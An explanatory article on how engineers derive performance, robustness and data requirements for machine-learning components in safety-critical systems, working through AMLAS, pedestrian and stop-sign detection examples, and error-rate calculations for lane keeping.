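# Deriving performance, robustness and data requirements for machine-learning components

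## What is a safety requirement on a machine-learning component?

A safety requirement states what a system must do, or must never do, to keep the risk of harm acceptable. Engineers derive these requirements from hazards, which are states or events that can lead to an accident, and then divide them among the parts of the system. In a growing number of systems, one of those parts is a machine-learning (ML) component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use that term in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* for an ML model, such as a neural network, together with the hardware and software that run it. The model itself is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers must therefore translate a safety requirement on the component into measurable properties of the model and of the data used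 to develop it.

Mistakes in specifying safety requirements can lead to deaths. In March 2018, one of Uber's autonomous vehicles struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) counts the accident among the failures that trace back to missing or misunderstood safety requirements.

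### From the hazard to the dataset

Pedestrian detection is the usual example in this literature. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, trace the example from the vehicle down to the training images. A self-driving car called Ego approaches a crossing in a town. The hazard is that Ego fails to stop for someone on the crossing, so the system safety requirement is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." This requirement would apply to any self-driving car, whether or not it uses ML.

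Ego's camera sends 30 images a second to an object detection component, which draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each pedestrian. Other components decide what to do and apply the brakes. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a still simpler split, between a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional braking controller. The detector's share of the vehicle's duty is called the allocated safety requirement. Gauerhof and colleagues state it as follows: when Ego is 50 metres from the crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Two refinements set numerical limits. The component should miss no object in more than 1 frame in 5, and it shall place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. None of these requirements depends on ML, so they would apply equally to a hand-programmed detector.

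*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) gives the general form of such a criterion, leaving open the values for the critical range, the number of images N, the true positive rate and the permitted deviation from the true position. Choosing those values is safety engineering, and it can go wrong. Gauerhof and colleagues justify the 50 metres as the distance Ego needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, if braking reduces its speed by roughly 20 km/h each second. At that rate Ego stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, covering 25 metres. The distance would be 50 metres if Ego braked half as hard, or if it travelled at full speed for an extra second and a half before braking, but the justification includes neither assumption. The longer distance errs on the safe side for braking but makes detection harder, because a pedestrian at 50 metres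 fills far fewer pixels than one at 25.

These figures hold only under stated conditions. For road vehicles, those conditions form the operational design domain (ODD), which is the environment, places, times of day and road features that engineers designed the system for. Ego's ODD is UK roads in daylight, in variable weather. Designers may exclude snow or darkness, provided that something stops the car from driving itself in them. A second kind of requirement, robustness, is that the component must maintain its performance in every situation Ego may meet inside the ODD. Outside the ODD, the car falls back on a fail-safe mode or a human driver, and engineers address the safety of that handover at the level of the whole vehicle.

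The ML safety requirement is one level lower and concerns the model alone. Hawkins and colleagues continue the same example with two performance requirements: the model must locate a feature to within 5 pixels of its actual position, and it must identify whether a person is present in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The position requirement is now in pixels instead of centimetres because the model's inputs and outputs consist of pixels. A pixel covers more of the street at greater distances, so for a given camera 5 pixels equal 50 centimetres at only one distance. Hawkins and colleagues offer the numbers as illustrations and do not derive them, but a real project would have to derive its own.

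The last step is to derive requirements on the data. If the detector has to work at 50 metres, the images must show pedestrians at distances up to 50 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public dataset of driving videos, against this requirement, and it failed because the pedestrians in most images are very close to the car. They also set requirements on the labels, which are boxes that human annotators draw to mark the right answer. Each box must contain the whole pedestrian. If an arm stuck out of the box, a model could pass the 50-centimetre test against the label but fail it against the actual pedestrian. The box also must not exceed the smallest adequate box by more than 10% in any dimension.

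That 10% rule also appears in the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, but as a requirement on the boxes that the *model* produces. Both versions make sense, but accurate annotations are not evidence that the model is accurate. The two requirements are easy to confuse because so much work on the subject stays on one level. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) observes that safety cases for automated driving state safety requirements for the whole system and performance requirements for single components, without an argument connecting the two.

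### Learning from examples

These models mostly come from supervised learning. Developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ), in which each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is its label, usually attached by a person. They assume that y = f(x) for some unknown function f. Training searches for a function h that approximates f. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs of h are from the labels. The aim is generalisation, which means that h should also work on inputs that were not among the n examples. This is difficult because, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a single frame of HD video contains over 6 million values, and no dataset can hold every scene that a car may encounter.

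In conventional software, engineers check the program against a specification written beforehand. In supervised learning, a dataset takes the specification's place. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, consider it a poor replacement. A specification covers all inputs, even infinitely many, whereas a training set contains only some cases, which may not represent the rest. Training cannot replace verification either, because it fits the model to the same examples that verification would have to check it against. Salay and Czarnecki also reviewed the software methods in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. By this measure, only about half remained usable without a specification (50% for verification, 52% for testing), even on the generous assumption that engineers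 can interpret the model's inner workings.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by an industrial group on ML certification, takes a milder view of data. It treats the dataset as one part of the specification, subject to the same tests of correctness, completeness and consistency as the written parts, and concedes that for some functions data may be the only way to express what the system should do. The two positions conflict only where there are no written requirements alongside the data. Salay and Czarnecki propose a partial specification, in which engineers write down whatever properties they can and accept that the list will never be complete.

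### What counts as a pedestrian

Even the word "pedestrian" is hard to define in a requirement. Merriam-Webster defines it as "a person going on foot", which, as the white paper notes, leaves out people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead doesn't solve the problem, because the dictionary defines that as "human", which needs its own definition, and so on without end. A human driver brakes for someone in a wheelchair without needing a definition. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between such implicit intentions and the explicit requirements available for building and checking a model. The gap arises when a machine takes over a task of perception or judgement from an accountable person, in surroundings too varied for anyone to list.

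The white paper accepts that this problem is old, since any definition outside mathematics has fuzzy edges. But it argues that ML does best where the gap between the concept and the available data is greatest, as with the concept "human" and an image made of coloured pixels.

Examples do not close the gap by themselves, because people choose and label them. When Gauerhof and colleagues examined JAAD for the kinds of pedestrian who use British crossings, they found children and a man pushing a buggy, but no people with disabilities. The dictionary has the same omission. Labels add further uncertainty. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. The figure may not carry over to pedestrians, but it suggests that a label records one person's idea of a concept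 on a particular day.

Many ML developers regard requirements as implicit in the data, which is convenient for ordinary cases but fails for rare and dangerous ones. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 labelled pedestrians, ten of them in wheelchairs. A model that misses all ten but finds everyone else still finds 99.9%. Training rewards a low error over the whole set, so it does very little to correct those ten misses. A test set from the same source will also contain few wheelchair users and will hardly reveal the fault. Salay and Czarnecki add that even a representative dataset can contain too few safety-critical cases, because such cases are rare in the world. With a written requirement to detect wheelchair users at 50 metres, developers know which images to collect and can test that group separately, though this helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of.

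### The basic measures

Requirements on a model use a few measures, most of which are calculated from four counts. Suppose a model outputs "yes" or "no" for each video frame to indicate whether a pedestrian is in the crossing area. A true positive is a correct "yes", and a true negative is a correct "no". A false positive is a "yes" when nobody is there, and a false negative is a "no" when somebody is. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 frames.

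| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a pedestrian | 45 (true positives, TP) | 15 (false positives, FP) | 60 |
| Model reports none | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 935 (true negatives, TN) | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Three ratios follow:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 980 / 1,000 = 0.98, the share of all answers that are correct.
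- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 45 / 60 = 0.75, the share of reported pedestrians who exist.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 45 / 50 = 0.90, the share of existing pedestrians whom the model reports. Another name for it is the true positive rate.

A useless model can have high accuracy. On these frames, a model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.95 and would satisfy the requirement of 0.93 quoted above, but its recall is zero. If Hawkins and colleagues meant recall by "accuracy", this model would fail the requirement.

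Recall also doesn't show how misses are distributed among pedestrians. Suppose the 50 frames show ten pedestrians for five frames each, and the model misses a pedestrian in five frames, giving a recall of 0.90. The misses might fall on five different people, which meets the limit of 1 missed frame in 5, or they might all fall on one person, whom the model never reports.

A detector that draws boxes must also put them in the right place. The common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A predicted box that contains the labelled box and is 10% wider and 10% taller has an IoU of 1 / 1.21, or about 0.83. A box that matches the labelled one except for a missing strip of 15% along one side scores higher, at 0.85, even though a person's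 arm may lie outside it. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) therefore proposes that a detection is safe only if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one, a condition the second box would fail.

Mean average precision (mAP) combines all this in a single score. Evaluators first fix an IoU, often 0.5, above which a box counts as a true positive. The detector attaches a confidence value to each box, and lowering the cut-off on that value normally raises recall at the expense of precision. Plotting precision p against recall r for every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for one class of object:

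AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

The mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. It does not use true negatives, because an image has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent. For the same reason, accuracy has no clear meaning for a detector that draws boxes.

### The safety case and AMLAS

Someone must be able to argue that the whole chain holds. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Paterson and colleagues note that regulators and standards already require one in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control. The broader term "assurance case" also covers other properties, such as security. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) uses the term in that sense and lists AMLAS among the current methods for systems that contain ML.

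AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli wrote it at the University of York, as part of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. According to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), Paterson first presented the process at a workshop in New York in February 2020, and the programme published the guidance on 4 February 2021. The same six people described the method again in the 2025 journal paper. AMLAS has six stages, each with a pattern for the safety argument, and mainly covers supervised learning completed before the system goes into use.

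AMLAS begins after the analysis of the whole system. Its inputs include the system safety requirements and the acceptable risk targets, which Hawkins and colleagues expect to come from domain experts or regulation. The first argument pattern includes the explicit assumption that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component. Whether Ego needs 25 metres or 50 is therefore a question for the vehicle's safety case.

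## How does AMLAS derive requirements on a model?

Engineers carry out the six stages of AMLAS alongside the component's development, and they may return to an earlier stage if a later one gives a poor result.

1. Safety assurance scoping: decide which safety requirements apply to the component.
2. Safety requirements assurance: translate them into measurable requirements on the model.
3. Data management: specify, collect and check the datasets.
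4. Model learning: train candidate models and choose one.
5. Model verification: test the chosen model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Model deployment: integrate the model into the system, test it there and monitor it.

The requirements on the model come from Stages 1 and 2.

### Stage 1: what the component must do

In the first of Stage 1's two activities, engineers write down the safety requirements allocated to the component. They work from the system safety requirements and from descriptions of the operating environment, the system, and the component's role and interfaces. The allocated requirements must control the risk from each known way the component can contribute to a hazard, and they must not mention a particular technology or metric.

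Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the criteria for acceptable risk can come from an existing system that does the same job, as well as from experts and regulation. They also show why the environment needs a careful description, using the example of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. The model is highly sensitive to the hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. A requirement that suits one hospital may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same hospital in a busier month.

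The allocation also depends on what else in the system could catch an error. If a component without ML does part of the same job, engineers may demand less of the ML component. Suppose that a car may miss at most 1 stop sign in 200, and that it has a map that lacks 1 sign in 10. If the camera's misses are independent of the gaps in the map, the camera may miss 1 sign in 20, because 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200. In practice the two may well be related. For example, a temporary sign at roadworks is probably not on the map, and it may also look unusual to the camera. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to take account of redundancy but give no rule for how much it should lower the requirements on the ML component.

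Human oversight raises the same difficulty. In cancer screening, the requirements on the model depend partly on how closely an independent clinician checks its output, so engineers must document how close that check is. But clinicians who have come to trust a system may stop checking closely. The allocation of requirements should also account for this tendency, known as automation bias.

In the second activity, engineers begin the safety argument. AMLAS supplies a template with gaps for the project's details. The template uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents an argument as a diagram of claims, strategies, context and evidence. The top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. Below it, the argument splits into one branch on how engineers develop the component and another on how they deploy it.

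### Stage 2: what the model must achieve

In Stage 2, which concerns only the model, engineers write the ML safety requirements, validate them, and argue that they are adequate. In the 2021 version, the main input is the list of allocated requirements, although engineers must also consider the system's architecture and environment. In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues make the descriptions of the system and its environment formal inputs.

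Every component must have both performance and robustness requirements. Performance requirements set thresholds on quantitative measures of the model's output. Robustness requirements specify that the model must keep performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, whether because of the environment, such as a flooded road, or the system, such as a failing sensor.

Both kinds must concern outputs that the system safety analysis has identified as safety-related. Hawkins and colleagues consider generic performance measures insufficient because errors differ in their consequences. If a model reads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph, the car slows down, but if it reads the sign as 70 mph, the car may speed up. Both errors lower the model's accuracy equally, so a useful requirement would limit how often the model reads a speed limit as higher than it is.

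They also warn against relying on a single measure. A cancer-screening model that flags every patient never misses a case, but it is useless to a clinic. Engineers usually have to set limits on both false negatives and false positives, and keep overall performance good enough for the system to do its job. Security, usability and interpretability belong among the ML safety requirements only where they affect safety.

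Setting these limits in advance changes who interprets society's vague standards of tolerable risk. Today that is often an accountable person, such as a driver or a doctor, who judges case by case. For a model, domain experts and developers have to agree on an interpretation at the design stage, before anyone knows the particular case.

Besides working from the top down, engineers must analyse the model's outputs for new ways of failing and report them to the team responsible for the whole system, which may then reassess a hazard. If the model could behave dangerously in a way nobody foresaw at system level, the engineers add a requirement to prevent it. They must also record any assumptions they discover, such as how reliable a sensor is.

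The next activity is validation, which checks that the ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the allocated safety requirements. The two most common approaches are expert review and simulation. In a review, domain experts read all the documentation and judge whether a model that met the requirements would make the system operate safely. Review works best when the requirements use terms the experts know. A radiologist can judge whether missing 1 cancer in 50 is tolerable, but may have little idea what a given mAP means for patients.

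Engineers simulate a system that meets the ML safety requirements and observe what happens in a set of operational scenarios. They don't need a trained model, because they can use a stand-in that makes as many errors as the requirements permit. The result depends on how they distribute the errors. If a detector may miss 1 frame in 20, scattered misses will hardly matter, but the same number of misses in a row could leave a sign undetected just when the car should start to brake. A requirement that permits both patterns is adequate only if the car copes with the worse one, so the simulation has to include it.

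At the end of Stage 2, engineers write its part of the argument that the model satisfies the allocated requirements. They must show that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and that the model meets the ML safety requirements. The validation results are evidence for the first claim, and verification in Stage 5 provides the evidence for the second.

The template also calls for two written justifications. In one, engineers explain how they turned a real-world concept into something measurable, and whether they left any allocated requirement partly uncovered. A limit on response time, for example, depends on the hardware as well as the model, so they can only test it on the integrated component. In the other, they explain why their validation method was good enough.

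### The stop-sign example

Paterson and colleagues apply these steps to a car that must obey traffic signs. A camera sends frames to an object detector, and each detection result updates the car's estimate of whether a stop sign is present. A separate component uses that estimate to choose what the car does.

The derivation begins with the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which might come from a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Engineers also need the number of stop signs the car will encounter in 1,000 miles. Dividing the acceptable misses by the number of signs gives the highest acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

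The detector has many chances to find each sign, because the sign appears in many frames. From the frame rate and the way the decision component combines frames, engineers can work out how many detections the car needs per sign. They must also determine how far away the car has to be when it recognises the sign, given its maximum speed and its worst braking performance in bad road conditions. Three allocated safety requirements result:

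- **SR1:** The detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability of detecting a stop sign where none exists shall be less than 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** The detector shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 is there because a car that stops without reason may be hit from behind or provoke other drivers into sudden overtaking. SR3 addresses complex junctions, where a car might obey a sign meant for traffic on another road. In Stage 2, Paterson and colleagues translate all three into a single performance requirement:

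- **MLR1:** The mean average precision in detecting a stop sign shall be no less than 0.90.

A robustness requirement, MLR2, extends MLR1 to rain, fog and other conditions.

Paterson and colleagues, who call the example illustrative, describe how engineers would calculate some of these figures and name the inputs. They give no values for the inputs and show no calculation, so all five figures are assertions. The table shows what a real project would need.

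| Figure | Inputs needed to derive it |
|---|---|
| 95% of frames (SR1) | Acceptable misses and expected signs per 1,000 miles, frame rate, speed, the decision component's rule for combining frames |
| 80 metres (SR1) | Maximum speed, worst-case braking, any delay before braking |
| 1% per frame (SR2) | Acceptable rate of false stops, frame rate, the rule for combining frames |
| 1.2 metres (SR3) | Road layouts and sign positions in the operating environment |
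| mAP of 0.90 (MLR1) | The relation between mAP and each of SR1, SR2 and SR3 |

An invented example shows why the missing steps matter. Suppose that the car meets 200 signs per 1,000 miles and that missing one of them is acceptable, so the limit is 0.5% per sign. Two detectors each succeed in 95% of the relevant frames. One misses a few scattered frames of every sign, and the car still stops each time. The other detects 190 signs in every frame and the remaining ten in none, so the car misses ten signs, ten times the limit.

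The words "any stop sign" in SR1 suggest that the 95% applies to each sign separately, which would rule out the second detector. But no real model will reach 95% for every sign it encounters, so engineers need to know how many signs may fall short. The derivation started from that number, the acceptable misses per 1,000 miles, but SR1 omits it. Engineers working on lane detection have derived a figure for the model from a tolerable accident rate, so the calculation is possible in principle.

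The 80 metres cannot be checked either. A car that brakes evenly at *a* m/s² from a speed of *v* m/s stops in *v*²/2*a* metres. If it starts braking without delay, it can stop within 80 metres from about 79 km/h with gentle braking (*a* = 3) and from about 112 km/h with hard braking (*a* = 6). SR1 also allows the detector to miss the first 5% of the frames. If the car keeps its speed until the first detection and then brakes evenly to a halt at the sign, it travels 7.6 metres during those frames and has about 72 metres left in which to stop. The text doesn't indicate whether the 80 metres allow for the missed frames.

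SR2 depends just as heavily on the decision component. At 30 frames a second, a false detection rate of 1% amounts to 18 frames a minute. If the car brakes only after ten detections in a row, scattered errors won't make it brake. But if the detector mistook an advertising board for a stop sign in ten consecutive frames, or a third of a second, the car would brake, even though ten false detections in a minute is a rate well below 1%.

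Stage 2 is meant to justify the step from SR1, SR2 and SR3 to MLR1. Paterson and colleagues choose mAP because it reflects recall, precision and the position of the box, and so combines the three requirements in one number. Yet they write that a single value can rarely define a safety threshold for performance. They accept that the 0.90 threshold needs support, and propose estimating distances from the development images to show that an overlap too poor for MLR1 also violates SR3. But safety requires the converse, that every violation of SR3 also violates MLR1.

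The allocated requirements remain in use after Stage 2. When choosing among candidate models in Stage 4, Paterson and colleagues compare them on SR1 and SR2. In Stage 6, the model has to run on the car's hardware with its weights stored at lower precision, and engineers repeat the verification to show that it can still satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3. A project that measured all three requirements directly would depend much less on the choice of mAP.

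### Criticisms and replies

Hawkins, who co-wrote AMLAS, has criticised its lack of detail. He and Shahbeigi credit the method with helping engineers to identify ML safety requirements and see what they must demonstrate. But they find no detailed guidance on how to write a clear requirement, what criteria to judge it by, or how to trace it back to the system. They make the same criticism of SACE, a companion method from York for the safety of a whole autonomous system, which is meant to supply the allocated requirements that AMLAS starts from. In June 2026, *From Failure to Alignment* still described the field's systematic techniques for specifying, analysing and assuring requirements on ML systems as limited.

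*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from York, shows what can go wrong. It adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards instead of labelled examples. In its example, a simulated vehicle has to reach a destination, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. The model controls the entire vehicle, so its requirements are the same as the vehicle's and pass from Stage 1 to Stage 2 without translation.

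Some of the requirements are still ambiguous. The hazard analysis found a substantial risk to the goods once the vehicle had spent a total of around 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, but the requirement is only that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". A vehicle that spent 15 timesteps in each of three zones would arguably comply, although its total of 45 is more than twice the limit. Another requirement rules out a collision "on any mission with probability of 0.1". Imrie and colleagues presumably mean that the probability of a collision must not exceed 0.1, but a tester has to guess. They judged the requirements clear enough for the engineers who would build the model. Shahbeigi and Hawkins co-wrote the paper, so even specialists in safety requirements can overlook such faults when they have no criteria to check against.

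Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour satisfaction arguments as a remedy. These are written explanations of how a system's design and operation meet a requirement. AMLAS already has a place for one in the justification of the translation, but it has no standard for judging the argument's quality.

AMLAS is meant for every industry, so it cannot prescribe specific numbers. How many stop signs a car may miss, for example, depends on the car, the roads and what society will accept. Paterson and colleagues therefore advise combining AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, such as SACE or ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise in road vehicles without any malfunction. This may improve the allocated requirements, but it doesn't help much with translating them into requirements on the model, because SACE leaves individual components to other guidance, which for ML components is AMLAS. AMLAS could still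 set general rules, such as requiring developers to specify whether each error rate applies per frame, per object or per mile.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving technology company Wayve, argue in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the evidence AMLAS calls for is complex and expensive to produce. Engineers have to do most of the work by hand, they say, because there are few tools for managing evidence or generating the safety case. They also object that GSN diagrams show the structure of an argument but offer limited guidance on the quality of its evidence, and that teams sometimes draw them to document decisions they have already made. An engineer could fill in the AMLAS template with an mAP of 0.90 and no supporting calculation, and the diagram would look complete.

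Chen and colleagues prefer Assurance 2.0, a framework in which the safety case must include possible counterarguments and answers to them. They supply spreadsheet templates from which software can draw the diagrams. The templates would save drafting time, and an explicit search for counterarguments might well have exposed the weaknesses in SR1. But their breakdown of requirements engineering is also a list of activities, from elicitation to management, and it contains no method for calculating a threshold, so people would still have to decide how many missed signs are acceptable.

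They also criticise AMLAS for concentrating on the period before deployment. They concede that it supports monitoring afterwards, but find that it doesn't fully address models that keep learning or adapting in use. AMLAS is mainly meant for models that finish learning before deployment, so this is a limit on its scope rather than a mistake. Paterson and colleagues plan to extend it to other forms of ML and to assurance throughout a system's life.

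Monitoring is part of Stage 6. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between online monitoring, which compares the component's performance in use with its Stage 2 requirements, and offline monitoring, which looks for changes that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable. If online monitoring reveals a violation, the system has to recover, for instance by switching to another component or mode of operation. Online monitoring is difficult because a car has no correct labels while it is driving. If its detector misses a stop sign, the monitor can detect the error only by using another source, such as a map or a second sensor, or evidence that conditions are outside those the engineers planned for.

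During the deployment of an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, the people applying AMLAS discovered through offline monitoring a hazard that they had not identified at the design stage. The system could correctly classify a case as positive but mark too little of the tissue. Such a case would have met a requirement on classification alone. After this discovery, they re-evaluated the original hazard analysis, which is part of the input to Stage 1.

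Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, how to justify the desired properties of the data in terms of safety, and how to build monitoring that keeps the requirements and the verification evidence valid throughout a system's life. They are also still evaluating whether AMLAS is practical and produces clear safety cases. The lack of precise metrics affects all the later stages, because developers select the data, choose the model and verify it against whatever measure they adopted in Stage 2.

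## How is an acceptable error rate calculated?

Someone first has to decide how often the whole system may cause harm. Engineers then divide that allowance among the system's parts and use probability to convert the ML component's share into an error rate per image. The result depends heavily on whether errors occur one at a time or in runs.

### Choosing a target

The target can come from an existing system, a standard, human performance or expert judgement. Some countries have made the comparison with existing systems a legal principle. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and US regulators require a new medical device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.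 The British principle is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing any further reduction against its cost and effort. Engineers can use this principle to decide when they may stop improving a system, but not to set an initial target.

Guidance for civil aircraft sets numerical limits on the probability of a failure, with lower limits for failures whose worst credible effects are more severe. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) cites a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one in a thousand hours, for a "minor" failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload.

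For many systems that contain ML, Dong and colleagues consider average human performance the most promising benchmark. Proposed targets for self-driving cars range from as safe as a human driver to a hundred times safer. But this benchmark requires data on human performance. Dong and colleagues could not set a numerical target for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables because nobody had collected enough data on human divers and remote operators.

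Without such data, engineers depend on expert judgement. Hawkins and colleagues want that judgement to draw on scientific knowledge (such as vehicle dynamics), law, ethics, and lessons from failures in similar systems.

The choice of source can change the target by orders of magnitude. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) puts the mean time between failures for human drivers, counting severe accidents as failures, at 1.3 × 10⁵, presumably in hours. That is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour. The lane-centring study described next starts from 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a target nearly 800 times stricter, although it counts departures from a safe area instead of severe accidents.

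### Keeping a car in its lane

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, carry a target all the way down to a model. Their car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. An ML model finds the lane markings in each camera frame, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane's centre, and a controller steers. The derivation begins with three requirements:

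- **The vehicle** shall stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- **The perception function** shall not misjudge the car's lateral position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- **The tracker** shall not extrapolate from earlier detections for more than 0.94 seconds.

The perception function therefore receives 47% of the vehicle's allowance. Shahbeigi and colleagues based the division on published failure rates for the components of self-driving cars, but they don't show the calculation.

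The distances are plausible. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on either side, so a steering error of 0.66 metres would leave 0.29 metres. The 0.94 seconds seems to follow from the 0.66 metres and the study's assumed maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². A car that accelerates sideways at that rate for 0.47 seconds, and then loses its sideways speed at the same rate, moves 3 × 0.47² = 0.66 metres in 0.94 seconds. The same calculation gives 1.5 metres for 143 frames, so the 143-frame limit must come from something else.

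A later requirement converts the 0.94 seconds into 94 frames, which implies a camera rate of 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. With a camera like Ego's, at 30 frames a second, they would last 4.8 seconds and the car would travel 148 metres. The perception requirement doesn't state a frame rate, so its limit in frames is incomplete.

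### A template for the requirement

Shahbeigi and colleagues consider ordinary requirement templates inadequate for ML. Under one widely used template, the detector would have to send the tracker the lane positions it has found whenever markings are visible, but it could comply while putting every marking in the wrong place. Their own template has eight fields. The table explains each field and shows how much of it the perception requirement already supplies.

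| Field | Meaning | In the perception requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | All ODD conditions |
| Condition | The circumstances that bring it into force | Not stated |
| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the output | Error in lateral position |
| Relation | How the metric must compare with the limit | Shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criteria | The numerical limit | 0.66 metres |
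| Input number | The number of frames over which to judge the metric | 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | The permitted likelihood of a violation | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | When the requirement must hold, for example always or at least 90% of the time | Not stated |

The "input number" field improves on the stop-sign example, because an engineer who fills it in has to say whether a limit applies to one frame or to a sequence. The "confidence" field is less clear, because Shahbeigi and colleagues define it as a share of the time but also say that it reflects uncertainty about the requirement, including its failure probability. A requirement that holds 90% of the time leaves the car unprotected for six minutes in every hour, whereas 90% confidence in an estimate does not measure how long the car is unprotected. They leave this field and the full derivations to a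 follow-up paper, which does not seem to have appeared by October 2026.

The authors use this template to write four requirements for the lane-detection component. These cover the position of detected markings, false detections, missed markings, and long runs of frames without a detection. The authors set a minimum marking length of 30 centimetres to avoid counting debris and flecks of worn paint, and they expect to refine it through testing.

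### From 143 frames to an accuracy of 0.889

The next step is to turn these requirements into properties of the model. Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Scattered errors do little harm. Systematic failures, which happen every time a particular input occurs, have a probability of 1 until somebody corrects them. No calculated error rate can make them acceptable, so developers have to eliminate them and repeat the safety process whenever they find a reproducible failure in validation. The calculation addresses the intermediate case, in which errors may persist for a while because consecutive images resemble each other.

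The probability of errors in all 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors were independent, the probability of 143 in a row would be p¹⁴³, where p is the error rate per frame. Setting this equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives p = 0.86, so the detector could be wrong in 86% of frames and still meet the target. This absurd result shows why independence is a poor assumption here. At 31 m/s and 100 frames a second, the car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so whatever caused an error in one frame is probably still there in the next.

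The study therefore assumes that errors become more likely as a run continues, with a growth factor of 1.05 per frame. It reports a limit of 0.027 on the initial error rate but does not print the formula. The following reconstruction gives the same value:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p = 0.027

If the calculation was done this way, it contains a mistake. The factors are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1, but they do from the 76th frame onward, and the last one is about 27. These factors inflate the product, so p has to be very small to compensate. If each factor is capped at 1, the same method permits an initial error rate of 24%. The mistake makes the requirement stricter, but the figure of 0.027 still doesn't follow from the assumption behind it. The study also gives no evidence for the factor of 1.05.

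Persistence can also be represented by a fixed probability q that the frame after a wrong one is also wrong. The probability that a run of 143 errors begins at a given frame is then p × q¹⁴². The table compares the error rates permitted under each assumption.

| Assumption about errors | Permitted error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent | 86% |
| Growth of 5% per frame, stopping at 1 | 24% |
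| Growth of 5% per frame, without a stop (reconstruction) | 2.7% |
| An error follows an error with probability 0.90 | 0.19% |
| An error follows an error with probability 0.95 | 0.00009% |
| One error means that all 143 frames are wrong | 0.00000006% |

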